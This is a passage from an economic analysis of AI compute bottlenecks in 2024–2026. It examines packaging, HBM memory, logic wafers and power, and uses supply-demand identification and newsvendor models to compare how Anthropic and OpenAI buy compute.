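Epoch AI's supply measures add to the difficulty. Its memory figure is the value of HBM sold, and its logic figure is based on wafers TSMC shipped. The four designers could have bought 90% of the HBM sold even if memory plants had run at half capacity all year. Only the packaging figure measures capacity, so it is the only one for which a share below 100% could indicate idle lines. Even then, according to the FAQ, the remainder combines unused capacity with purchases by other designers, partners' stocks and errors in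 the model.

Buyers' share of an input can also rise while the input gets easier for them to obtain. The four designers took roughly two thirds of HBM in 2024 and about 90% in 2025, partly because American export controls shut out Chinese customers, which left more memory for the four.

The shares are more useful for showing how much the four could gain by outbidding everyone else. If they had bought every packaging wafer and memory stack in 2025, they would have had about 15% more packaging and 11% more memory. Any further increase would have required new factories. They could in principle have expanded their logic supply eight- to tenfold before needing new factories. High shares therefore show that AI designers would soon run short if their demand outgrew new capacity. To find out whether they did run short, we need evidence about queues, prices, unused stock and buyers' behavior.

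### Packaging in late 2024 and early 2025

The case for packaging rests mainly on the second test. Epoch AI gives the four designers' share of packaging capacity by quarter. Multiplying it by capacity, calculated from the midpoints of the year-end estimates, gives the number of wafers they used:

| Quarter | Capacity (thousand wafers) | Share used | Wafers used (thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 104 | 98% | 102 |
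| Q1 2025 | 125 | 99% | 123 |
| Q2 2025 | 149 | 83% | 124 |
| Q3 2025 | 173 | 86% | 149 |
| Q4 2025 | 198 | 84% | 166 |

Between the end of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, packaging capacity and its use both rose by about a fifth, as we would expect if packaging were the limit. In the second quarter, capacity rose by another fifth but use stayed level, which suggests that something else had become the limit. TSMC's chief executive said repeatedly that packaging was "sold out through 2025 and into 2026". Being sold out that far ahead fits the first test, though TSMC had other customers and stood to benefit from saying so.

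The break in the second quarter may be less sharp than it appears in the table. The capacity figures assume steady expansion, so if TSMC opened most of its new lines late in the year, its existing lines may have been nearly full in the spring as well. Export rules in April stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that had sold about 350,000 units a quarter, and this alone could have kept packaging use level. The average also combines two processes. According to industry reports cited by Epoch AI, stocks of the older CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025, while supply of CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's new Blackwell chips use, remained tight. The overall figure of 83% could therefore hide a shortage in the process Nvidia most needed.

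Some of the scarce packaging capacity also went into chips that were never used. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia wrote down 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after the April rules, most of them packaged in the preceding months, when the packaging lines were fullest. If Nvidia had foreseen the rules, it could have used that capacity for chips it was allowed to sell.

Despite these doubts, packaging was probably the binding constraint on AI chip production until about the first quarter of 2025. The four designers were using all the available packaging capacity, and their use rose when capacity rose. By the end of 2025, capacity had nearly doubled, and they no longer used all of it.

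### Memory through 2025 and 2026

For memory, the third test gives the clearest evidence. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that large customers offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix and even to pay for ASML's lithography machines. A customer who expected to be able to buy all the memory it wanted would have no reason to fund a supplier's factory. But these are reported offers, not payments, and a customer might make one mainly to get ahead of rivals in the queue.

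The second test is harder to apply, because some buyers can get more of an input even while its total sales fall. World sales of HBM fell from about $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. The four designers still used a fifth more packaging, because they could take memory that Chinese buyers had been taking. Memory evidently did not limit them that winter. From that first quarter to the end of 2025, HBM sales rose by 72% and the four designers' packaging use by 35%. Both series depend on uncertain quarterly estimates, but the difference fits a change in the chips, which came to need much more memory.

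That change complicates the claim that memory was scarce. In the minimum model, m is the memory that one chip needs, and the designer chooses it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288. A supply of 288 million gigabytes would be enough for 3.6 million H100s, about 2 million H200s or 1 million B300s. The B300 is much faster, so the drop in total compute is far smaller than the drop in chip count. But Nvidia could have made more chips with less memory in each, and it presumably decided that customers who run models with long contexts would rather have the memory. Part of the shortage therefore resulted from what buyers wanted.

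Spending shifted in the same way. The four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to HBM. Memory's share of component costs rose from roughly half to two thirds. Higher spending does not by itself imply a high shadow price, though, because a designer that puts more memory in each chip will spend more even in a well-supplied market.

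By the camel test, designers whose chips needed little memory should have gained market share if memory was scarce. Instead Nvidia, which was moving to its most memory-intensive chip, increased its share of world HBM from 46% to 69%. The test may mislead here because the largest chip buyer can reserve memory years ahead and leave the shortage to others, whereas no business in a poor country can pay to avoid bad roads. Nvidia's success is then evidence that it had priority access to memory.

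Some of those others don't use HBM. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the kind of memory found in ordinary computers. In June 2026 TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that PC makers might cope with memory shortages by using less memory and lowering their specifications, as Wang reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026). Wei doesn't sell memory, so he had less reason to exaggerate the shortages.

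Memory is therefore the most likely binding input from the second half of 2025. Epoch AI says the bottleneck will likely last through 2027.

### Leading-edge logic

Phones, PCs and network equipment use most of the world's advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more wafers made with the newest process, 3-nanometer, than all four AI designers together. The plants were busy in 2024 and 2025, but an AI designer could get more wafers by outbidding a phone company. If the four designers had doubled their 12% share with no increase in production, other buyers would have given up about 14% of their wafers. Limited supply therefore mainly makes expansion more expensive rather than preventing it, which is why Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint.

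It will probably become harder, because the next generation of AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin, uses the 3-nanometer process. Epoch AI's supply estimates add up to about 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025, of which only 1.4 million were 3-nanometer. If all the AI designers' wafers had come from that smaller pool, they would have taken about 27% of it instead of 10% of the whole. Doubling the number of wafers they used would have raised that share to more than half. This somewhat overstates the pressure, since the newer process fits more circuitry on each wafer and TSMC was expanding it quickly, with over 60% more 3-nanometer wafers in the fourth quarter than in the first.

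By June 2026 Wei was saying that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply. Wang quotes him as saying, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck." He also said that restrictions "are everywhere". He was speaking to reporters after a shareholders' meeting, and TSMC's share price had more than doubled in a year, so he had good reason to describe demand as enormous. But admitting that TSMC couldn't fill orders also gave customers a reason to try its competitors. More specifically, he said that TSMC couldn't get enough chipmaking equipment, and that the equipment makers blamed their own suppliers for a lack of components. If so, TSMC could not have relieved the shortage quickly, however much it spent. Equipment makers' delivery times would be one way to check this.

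### Power and finished buildings

Chips that nobody can switch on would be evidence that none of the three components is the limit on deployed compute. The best-known claim of this kind comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. On a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman in late 2025, he described "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. He said his problem was a lack of "warm shells", not of chips. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains that shells are data center buildings with power and water already in place. The missing input may therefore have been electricity, or construction near a place that had electricity.

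Nadella did not say how many chips were idle or for how long. Some would have been idle anyway, since even a normal delay of one quarter leaves about a fifth of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 not yet running. A power shortage would make the delay longer. But installation at CoreWeave got faster over the same months, so even if a lack of buildings limited Microsoft, it did not limit every company.

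It is also unclear whether the shortage at Microsoft had an external cause. Microsoft had slowed its data center construction earlier in the year, and Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) suggests that a lack of power was the reason. But the slowdown could equally have caused the shortage, since a company that builds less in the spring has fewer finished buildings in the autumn. Wccftech's *Microsoft CEO Doesn't Want Buy Over One Generation of NVIDIA AI GPUs* points to a second decision, to avoid buying too many chips of a single generation. Because newer chips make older ones less valuable, this would be sensible whether or not the company had the space and power to use them.

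Nadella's remark is good evidence that Microsoft had some idle chips in late 2025, but very little evidence of how many chips were idle worldwide. He had a motive to blame power, because doing so makes delays look like someone else's fault. But investors don't like to hear that a company has bought expensive chips it can't use, so his remark is more credible than a seller's boast about demand.

A company can have idle chips during a worldwide chip shortage. Suppose Microsoft has 100 chips and power for 70, while a rival has 60 chips and power for 90. Together they have 160 chips and power for 160, but only 130 chips are running. Power for one more chip at Microsoft would put another chip to use, as would one more chip at the rival, so both limits have a positive shadow price. Moving 30 chips from Microsoft to the rival would put every chip to use without any new production. Nadella's claim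 that he lacks power and memory makers' claim that they have sold out can therefore both be true.

In 2025 OpenAI added roughly a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that rate, a power shortage that delayed a one-gigawatt site would keep about a million H100-equivalents out of use, if they could not be installed elsewhere. That was between 6 and 8% of the AI compute in service worldwide at the end of 2025. Delays at several such sites would noticeably reduce the worldwide total, and a delay at one could be the main influence on a single developer's growth.

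A delay at a US site is evidence of a power limit only if chips were ready for it. Builders also postpone projects because a tenant withdrew or a lender hesitated, and in those cases the limit is demand or financing. On-site generation is stronger evidence, by the third test. A developer that installs its own gas turbines, and pays more for their electricity than the grid would charge, is paying for an earlier start. The extra cost per chip is a lower bound on the shadow price of power at that site. If the turbines are cheaper than the grid, their use is not evidence of a power limit.

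Chips can also sit unused for reasons other than weak demand or a lack of power at American data centers. Nvidia ended 2025 with around 700,000 H200s in stock, which, according to Epoch AI, it probably intended to sell to Chinese customers once it had permission to export them. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this stock had more than half the peak computing power of Anthropic's whole fleet at the time. At production cost, the H200s made up over a quarter of Nvidia's finished goods.

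Power therefore limited at least one large buyer in late 2025, while memory remained the more likely limit on total AI compute worldwide. If power became the main limit, stocks of unsold or uninstalled chips would grow across many companies. Queues for memory would then shorten, because buyers have little reason to pay for memory in chips they can't run.

These tests can isolate every term in the minimum except the budget. The model compares B / p with the other limits at a fixed price, but sellers can raise the price when chips are short. Suppose buyers have $4.2 million, chips cost $30,000 each, and suppliers can make 100. The budget would buy 140 chips, so supply is the limit. If sellers raise the price to $42,000, the budget buys exactly 100, so it appears to be a limit as well.

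## Why prices and quantities alone cannot separate demand from supply

When sellers can raise the price of a chip from $30,000 to $42,000 in a shortage, buyers' budgets and suppliers' capacity together determine both the price and the number of chips sold. Economists call this simultaneity. A demand curve gives the quantity buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity sellers would offer. In any period we observe only one price and one quantity, at the point where the two curves cross. Both curves have usually moved by the next period, so a line through several of these points generally follows neither curve.

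The economist Henry Moore ran into this problem in 1914, when he found that the price of pig iron rose with output and presented the result as a new type of demand curve. *Who Invented IV Regression?* (Stock and Trebbi, 2003) reports that Philip Wright, reviewing Moore's book a year later, explained that it could be the supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Business conditions had changed the demand for iron while supply conditions stayed much the same. Wright warned that Moore "would not stand high as a prophet among producers of pig iron" if they doubled their output in the hope of higher prices, as quoted in *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025), an editorial on Wright's work.

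Working (1927) explained in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* that, in general, whether a line fitted to prices and quantities resembles a demand curve or a supply curve depends on which of the two shifts more. Both have shifted a great deal for AI chips.

### One year's growth, divided two ways

The model is easiest to use with changes in logarithms, written dq for quantity and dp for price:

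demand: dq = u − e × dp

supply: dq = v + n × dp

Here u is the growth in what buyers would want if the price stayed the same, and v is the growth in what suppliers would offer at that same price. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, n, is the percentage by which suppliers raise output. Because both equations must hold at once, we can solve them for the two changes we observe:

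dp = (u − v) / (e + n)

dq = (n × u + e × v) / (e + n)

The demand shift therefore contributes n × u / (e + n) to growth in quantity, and the supply shift contributes e × v / (e + n).

Suppose that quantity rises 2.7-fold in a year and price rises 30%, so dq is 0.99 and dp is 0.26. These numbers are roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and its 30% figure for GPU rental prices in early 2026. The two figures come from different periods, so the case is only an illustration. If e is 1, u is 0.99 + 0.26, or about 1.26. The rest depends on n.

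| | n = 0.5 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in what buyers would want at the old price | 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Growth in what suppliers would offer at the old price | 2.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Growth in quantity if only demand had shifted | 1.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Growth in quantity if only supply had shifted | 1.8-fold | 1.05-fold |
| Demand shift's share of log growth | 42% | 95% |

If n is 0.5, a 30% higher price raises chip output by only 14%, so most of the growth must have come from suppliers offering more at any given price. If n is 3, the same price rise more than doubles output by itself, so a supply shift explains little of the growth. An analyst who credits growth to developers' demand and one who credits it to chip supply can both fit these data perfectly. They disagree about n, which can't be determined from the data. The assumed value of e matters less. Raising it from 0.5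 to 2 lowers the demand share from 57% to 31% when n is 0.5, and from 97% to 92% when n is 3.

The value of n also depends on how long suppliers have to respond. Within a quarter they can hardly raise output, so n is close to zero, but over several years they can build plants, so n is larger. This makes v hard to interpret. A packaging line that opens this year counts as a supply shift, because this year's price did not cause it, yet TSMC may have built it in response to orders from two years ago. Even if supply shifts account for 58% of a year's growth, some of that may result from earlier demand.

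Collecting more years of data doesn't solve the problem. If shifts in demand and supply are unrelated, the slope of a line fitted to many years of price and quantity changes is an average of n and −e, weighted by the variances of u and v respectively. This is Working's point in algebraic form. If n is 0.5, e is 1, and demand shifts have twice the variance of supply shifts, the slope is zero. An observer would then see no relation between price and quantity, even though both curves slope normally.

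### What the signs show

If price and quantity both rise, demand must have shifted outward, whatever the elasticities are. The demand shift u equals dq + e × dp, where dq is positive and e × dp is at least zero. In the example, buyers would have wanted at least 2.7 times as much at the old price, even if they ignored price entirely.

| Price | Quantity | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Demand shifted outward |
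| Down | Up | Supply shifted outward |
| Up | Down | Supply shifted inward |
| Down | Down | Demand shifted inward |

A rise in both price and quantity does not exclude a supply shift. The supply shift v equals dq − n × dp, which in the example is positive if n is below 3.8, zero if n is 3.8 and negative if n is higher. The editorial on Wright notes that analysts can bound an elasticity if they know which way a curve moved. The supply of AI chips almost certainly shifted outward, since TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. So n was below 3.8 in the example, but the demand share could still be almost anything below 100%.

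### Rental prices and the price of new chips

Rental prices reflect current demand for compute relative to the chips already in data centers. The price of a new chip also depends on what its buyer expects to earn from it over several years. Suppose a chip earns $10,000 a year after running costs for five years, and its buyer discounts future income at 10% a year. The chip is worth about $38,000. If higher rents raise its earnings by 30% for the first year only, its value rises by about 7%. If earnings stay 30% higher for all five years, its value rises by 30%. High rents therefore do little to encourage chip production unless buyers expect them to last.

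Some evidence suggests that buyers did. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes customers renewing contracts for H100s, by then an old chip, until 2028. Shares in companies that rent out chips were near the bottom of their recent range while rents rose, which suggests that stock market investors were less confident.

Epoch AI's figure of 30% dates from May 2026. The size of the rise since then depends on the chip and the measure. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year contracts. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, gives prices from the data company Silicon Data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn, another data company.

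| Source of data | Chip | Period | Change in hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 |
| Silicon Data | H100 | January to August 2026 | just under $2 to nearly $3 |
| Silicon Data | B200 | January to August 2026 | just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 |
| Ornn | H100 | January to October 2026 | up 35% |
| Ornn | B200 | January to October 2026 | up 120% |
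| Ornn | H200 | January to October 2026 | up 160% |

Rents rose on every measure, so the conclusion about signs holds for the whole year. World compute capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the year to November, so buyers would have wanted at least 2.6 times as much compute at the old rents. The size of the price change is much less certain. Replacing the 30% in the worked example with Ornn's 120% for the B200 raises the demand share from 42% to 60% when n is 0.5. When n is 3, the share rises to about 135%, which would mean that supply had contracted.

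Over shorter periods, even the direction of the price change can depend on which prices are used. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), Ornn's rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices rose over the same months. Because quantity was growing, falling rents would mean that supply shifted outward that quarter, while rising contract prices would mean that demand did. The contract prices probably deserve more weight, because most renting is done under contracts of six months or longer.

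Advertised prices are a poorer guide. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 according to one index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Companies that rent by the hour usually post a fixed price and change it only when their machines have been full or empty for some time. *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the rental company Nebius raised its posted rates by 17 to 21% from October 1. Demand may have been building for months before then.

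Supply also contributed to the higher rents. SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices surged in January, that server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and that some operators delayed or abandoned new deployments as a result. Demand from OpenAI and Anthropic may well have been the main cause, as Epoch AI thinks, but rents would have risen less if those deployments had gone ahead.

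### Memory and packaging prices

Memory prices have risen far more than rents. The price of DRAM, the memory inside HBM stacks, rose about 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to TheStreet's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals* (2026). How much demand grew depends on e. If the quantity sold stayed the same and e were 1, buyers would have wanted 90% more at the old price. If e were 0.2, because computers can't work without memory and their makers buy nearly as much when its price rises, demand would have had to grow only 14%.

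The supply of ordinary DRAM also shrank. TheStreet describes all three large memory makers converting production lines to HBM, which earns several times as much per wafer. In the market for PC memory, this was an inward supply shift. But AI demand caused it, so an analyst studying the whole memory industry would attribute much of the same price rise to demand.

Packaging prices moved later and by less. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* said in October that TSMC might raise advanced packaging prices by as much as 20%, though TSMC had not confirmed this. It also cited industry estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity would grow from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027. If both happen, price and quantity will rise together, which would normally show that demand had shifted outward. However, that inference is valid only if the price balances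 demand and supply, and TSMC's price may not have balanced them.

### When sellers hold prices down

At TSMC's shareholders' meeting in June 2026, C.C. Wei said he would like to raise prices but ruled out the kind of sudden increase that memory companies had made. "That's not sustainable," he said, according to Daily Sabah's *TSMC bets on further AI growth, signals interest in higher chip prices*. A company that holds its price down when it can't fill every order has to decide which customers go without, which economists call rationing.

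When a seller keeps its price below the level that would balance the market, the quantity sold is the smaller of demand and supply. *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium* (Fair and Jaffee, 1972) developed ways to estimate such a model. One of them treats a rising price as a sign of excess demand, so the observed quantity lies on the supply curve when prices rise and on the demand curve when they fall. *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium* (Maddala and Nelson, 1974) showed how to estimate both curves without knowing which periods had shortages. For each observed quantity, its method adds the likelihood of that quantity with demand as the smaller amount to the likelihood with supply as the smaller amount.

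Neither method would work well for TSMC. Its prices were fairly steady until 2026, so Fair and Jaffee's price rule would miss a shortage that the company's chief executive described. Maddala and Nelson's method doesn't need a price signal, but it needs correctly specified demand and supply equations and a long series of data, and the AI chip boom has so far lasted only about four years, or some 16 quarters.

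Rationing also makes the earlier calculations misleading. Suppose the price stays fixed for a year while supply grows 2.7-fold, and buyers want more than they can get throughout. The simultaneous equations would attribute 33% of the growth to demand if n were 0.5 and 75% if n were 3. But if demand had grown slightly less, suppliers would still have sold everything they made, so the extra demand had no effect on that year's quantity.

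Price and quantity can also both rise when the demand curve has not moved. Suppose that buyers want 150 units at the current price and a supplier can make only 100. A year later, the supplier can make 130 and raises its price by 10%. If the elasticity of demand is 1, buyers now want about 136 units and get 130. A rise in TSMC's packaging price could likewise partly reflect the company moving closer to a price it could have charged earlier.

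TSMC seems to have been moving in that direction since the summer. In July, The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* relayed a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC would raise base prices by 5 to 10% from the start of 2027. Nikkei's sources said the increases would cover the rising costs of materials, equipment and overseas plants. If so, part of the price increase reflects an inward supply shift. Sims's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* reports that TSMC might charge a further 10 to 15% for orders beyond customers' original projections. Higher costs are less likely to account for this surcharge. If customers pay it, the surcharge is a rough lower bound on how far the base price was below what some buyers would pay.

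Being able to pay the price still does not guarantee a customer capacity. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) describes a Chinese report from November that TSMC also considers a customer's finances and how far along its data centers are when it allocates capacity.

Rental companies also ration compute, at least sometimes. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis contacted providers seeking just 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers had none left. Customers who already had machines at posted rates refused to give them up. The rise in rental prices in those months understated how scarce compute had become.

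### Double ordering

When chips are rationed, analysts can't directly observe demand at the current price, so they often use orders instead. But rationing gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose three cloud companies each need 100 chips, but their supplier can make only 200 and fills the same fraction of every order. Each company receives about 67. Next time each orders 150, hoping to receive two thirds of that, or 100. Total orders are now 450, so the supplier can fill only 44% of them, and each company again receives about 67. If each then orders 225, the apparent shortage has grown from 100 chips to 475, although the real one is still 100. When capacity reaches 300, the companies can cancel more than half of their orders and still get all the chips they need. Buyers can also inflate total orders by placing the same order with several suppliers and keeping whichever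 delivery comes first.

Outsiders can't count such orders, and the evidence of them for AI chips is indirect. Under TSMC's reported terms, a customer must pay cash for any part of an order above its credit limit, which makes unneeded chips expensive to order. Checking on a customer's data centers would expose some of these orders. Both measures would make sense if TSMC suspected that customers were exaggerating their needs, but it may only want to avoid unpaid bills. The surcharge on orders beyond a customer's projections instead encourages exaggeration, because a customer can avoid it by projecting too much at the start.

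By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC evidently believes most of the customer orders it is buying machines to fill. It could still be wrong, because a supplier can't tell inflated orders from real ones until customers cancel.

Early buying also distorts estimates of demand growth. SemiAnalysis describes rental companies that bought hardware ahead of expected price rises, which tightened supply and pushed prices up further. These companies took and paid for the chips, but they would otherwise have bought some of them later. Purchases in a year of early buying therefore overstate how fast demand is growing, and purchases in the following year are likely to look weak.

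### Finding something that moves only one curve

Wright's solution, in an appendix to his 1928 book *The Tariff on Animal and Vegetable Oils*, was to find an outside factor that moves one curve and leaves the other alone. Economists now call this an instrument. To estimate the supply elasticity n, he needed a factor A that changed demand but not supply. He multiplied every term of the supply equation by A and added up the results over all periods. Because A is unrelated to the supply shifts v, the products A × v sum to roughly zero, which leaves

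n = sum of (A × dq) / sum of (A × dp).

If the instrument raises price by 10% and quantity by 5%, n is about 0.5. If it raises price by the same 10% but quantity by 30%, n is about 3. For butter and flaxseed, Stock and Trebbi infer that Wright used the price of a substitute as the variable that shifts demand and the yield per acre as the variable that shifts supply.

A valid instrument must have a clear effect on price, since otherwise the formula divides by something close to zero. It must also be unrelated to every other influence on the curve we want to estimate. We can confirm the first condition with data, but we mostly have to argue for the second.

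AI model releases are a poor instrument for demand, although the investor Tunguz observed in April 2026 that every major release since September 2025 had come before or together with a jump in the rental price of Nvidia's B200. That price had more than doubled in six weeks. With frequent releases and a volatile price, some matches would occur by chance. More seriously, developers can choose when to release a model and may wait until they have enough chips to serve it, which would make the release date depend on supply. Even if it didn't, this instrument would estimate how many more rental hours owners offer within a few weeks when demand rises, while the number of installed chips is almost fixed. To find out whether orders drive compute growth, we need to know how many more chips suppliers make over a year or several years.

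To estimate the elasticity of demand, we need something that shifts supply without being driven by demand. Memory prices don't meet this condition, because they rose largely as a result of AI developers and cloud companies wanting so much memory. They do affect the cost of an AI server, and their surge in January 2026 delayed some deployments. But months with high memory prices are also months with high demand for compute, so the estimate would mix the effect of higher costs with the effect of higher demand.

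Smartphone sales come closer to Wright's yield per acre. A slump in phone sales for reasons unrelated to AI would free advanced logic wafers for AI chips. This would have had little effect in 2025, when logic was not the main limit, but it could matter more as AI chips move to the 3-nanometer process. By 2026, however, AI demand had made memory so expensive that, as Sims reports, makers of PCs and game consoles had raised their prices sharply. If phone makers do the same and sell fewer phones as a result, phone sales will no longer be independent of AI demand.

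An earthquake that stops a chip plant, or an export rule whose date depends on politics, is more plausibly independent of developers' demand. But Wright's formula averages over many periods, and such events are rare. With only one or two events, we have to examine each separately.

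## How developers decide how much compute to buy

A developer reserves most of its compute a year or more before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in. It has to turn customers away if it reserves too little, and it pays for machines it doesn't use if it reserves too much. A developer that fears unused capacity can sensibly order so little that it usually runs short, even when suppliers would have sold it more.

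### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let c_u be the margin that a developer loses for each unit of compute it lacks, and c_o its loss on each unit it doesn't use. Suppose it has already ordered q units, and F(q) is the probability that demand will be no higher than q. One more unit gains c_u if demand exceeds q and loses c_o if it doesn't, so the unit is worth ordering as long as

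(1 − F(q)) × c_u > F(q) × c_o.

The developer should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens when

F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

If an unused unit costs three times the lost margin, this ratio is 1/4, so the developer should order enough to meet demand at the 25th percentile of its forecast. Suppose its median forecast is 7-fold growth and the distribution is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve. Suppose also that this curve has a standard deviation of 0.5. The 25th percentile of a bell curve is 0.674 standard deviations below the middle, so the developer should prepare for growth of 7 × e^(−0.674 × 0.5), or about 5-fold.

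| Cost of an unused unit, relative to a missing one | Percentile to order for | Growth to prepare for | The same, if the standard deviation is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75th | 9.8-fold | 13.7-fold |
| Equal | 50th | 7-fold | 7-fold |
| Three times | 25th | 5.0-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Nine times | 10th | 3.7-fold | 1.9-fold |

Greater uncertainty lowers the order when unused compute is the costlier mistake and raises it when missing compute is.

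A developer that buys enough compute for 5-fold growth will run short in three outcomes out of four. If demand grows 7-fold, it can serve only 71% of that demand. Its executives can then truthfully say that customers want more than the company can supply, even if chip suppliers had offered enough for 8-fold growth. Anthropic's statement that demand exceeds its compute could reflect either a shortage of chips or a cautious order. To tell which, we would need to know whether suppliers would have accepted a larger order at the time.

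### Amodei's argument for limiting purchases

In the February 2026 podcast *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why he didn't buy more compute. Amodei expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, which would seem to justify almost any purchase. He replied that he is less sure how soon such systems would earn trillions of dollars, and that it might take one year, two, or conceivably five. Reserving and building a data center takes a year or two, and a company that misjudges the timing of its revenue by a couple of years can ruin itself.

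He starts from Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, to roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could reserve compute costing $1 trillion a year from that date, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he says, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt." If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the annual bill. Anthropic therefore bought enough compute for strong growth but not for tenfold growth, and accepted the risk of having to turn customers away.

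Suppliers could not have filled the trillion-dollar order. Amodei estimates that a gigawatt of compute costs $10 to $15 billion a year, so $1 trillion would pay for 67 to 100 gigawatts for a year. By his rough figures, the whole industry would add 40 to 55 gigawatts in 2026 and 2027 combined. When he discusses a $10 trillion order, he acknowledges that so much compute can't be produced. Fear of bankruptcy can therefore explain Anthropic's orders only up to the amount that suppliers could have delivered.

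Amodei's account of the industry's margins seems at first to favor larger orders. In his simplified example, $50 billion of inference compute supports $150 billion of revenue. A developer therefore loses $2 of margin for each dollar of compute it is short and $1 for each dollar it leaves unused, which makes the newsvendor ratio 2/(2+1), or 2/3. Under the demand forecast above, the developer should prepare for 8.7-fold growth.

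Long contracts mean a developer should prepare for less growth. Suppose it can make up a shortage after one year but has to pay for unneeded compute for five. A shortage then costs $2 and unneeded compute costs $5, so the ratio falls to 2/7 and the developer should prepare for about 5.3-fold growth. This is close to a worst case, since demand may catch up before the contracts end, but Anthropic's contracts are hard to leave. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and would owe about 80% of it regardless of usage. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

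The rule also assumes that every unused unit costs the same. For a young company, the last few unused units can cost far more, because they may cause a bankruptcy that also destroys its future profits. Amazon has other businesses that could absorb the loss from a mistake, which may help explain why it could plan $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts that figure with Anthropic's more modest plans.

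A developer that buys more compute than its customers need can use the rest for research. Amodei says that such a company would train stronger models but lose money, and that each extra dollar of research compute brings a smaller improvement than the one before. A company that underestimates demand makes a profit but has less compute left for research.

Anthropic's results in 2026 fit this description. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic links this increase to buying the capacity in advance.

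### OpenAI's argument for buying more

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the opposite case in November 2025, telling readers in a remark quoted by PC Gamer that the risk of too little computing power is "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much." According to AFP (2025), he argued that large infrastructure projects take years and that shortages were already forcing OpenAI and its competitors to limit their products and delay new features. SpaceDaily reported that OpenAI was then considering commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of 2025.

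The newsvendor rule makes Altman's remark more precise. When an order is the right size, the probability of a shortage divided by the probability of a surplus equals c_o / c_u. So if shortages cost more than surpluses, shortages should happen less often. If shortages are both costlier and more likely than surpluses for a developer, it has ordered too little and should order more, unless a lack of supply or money prevents it.

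Altman has also called compute the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"*. If more compute leads to better products that attract more customers, demand depends partly on how much compute the developer orders. The newsvendor rule treats demand as given, so it would recommend too small an order. Amodei's point about diminishing returns limits this argument.

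In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that "compute is now a product constraint" and that its lead in capacity over Anthropic was growing, as Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's compute strategy a "strategic misstep", according to crypto.news. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI had good reason to present its expensive buildout as an advantage.

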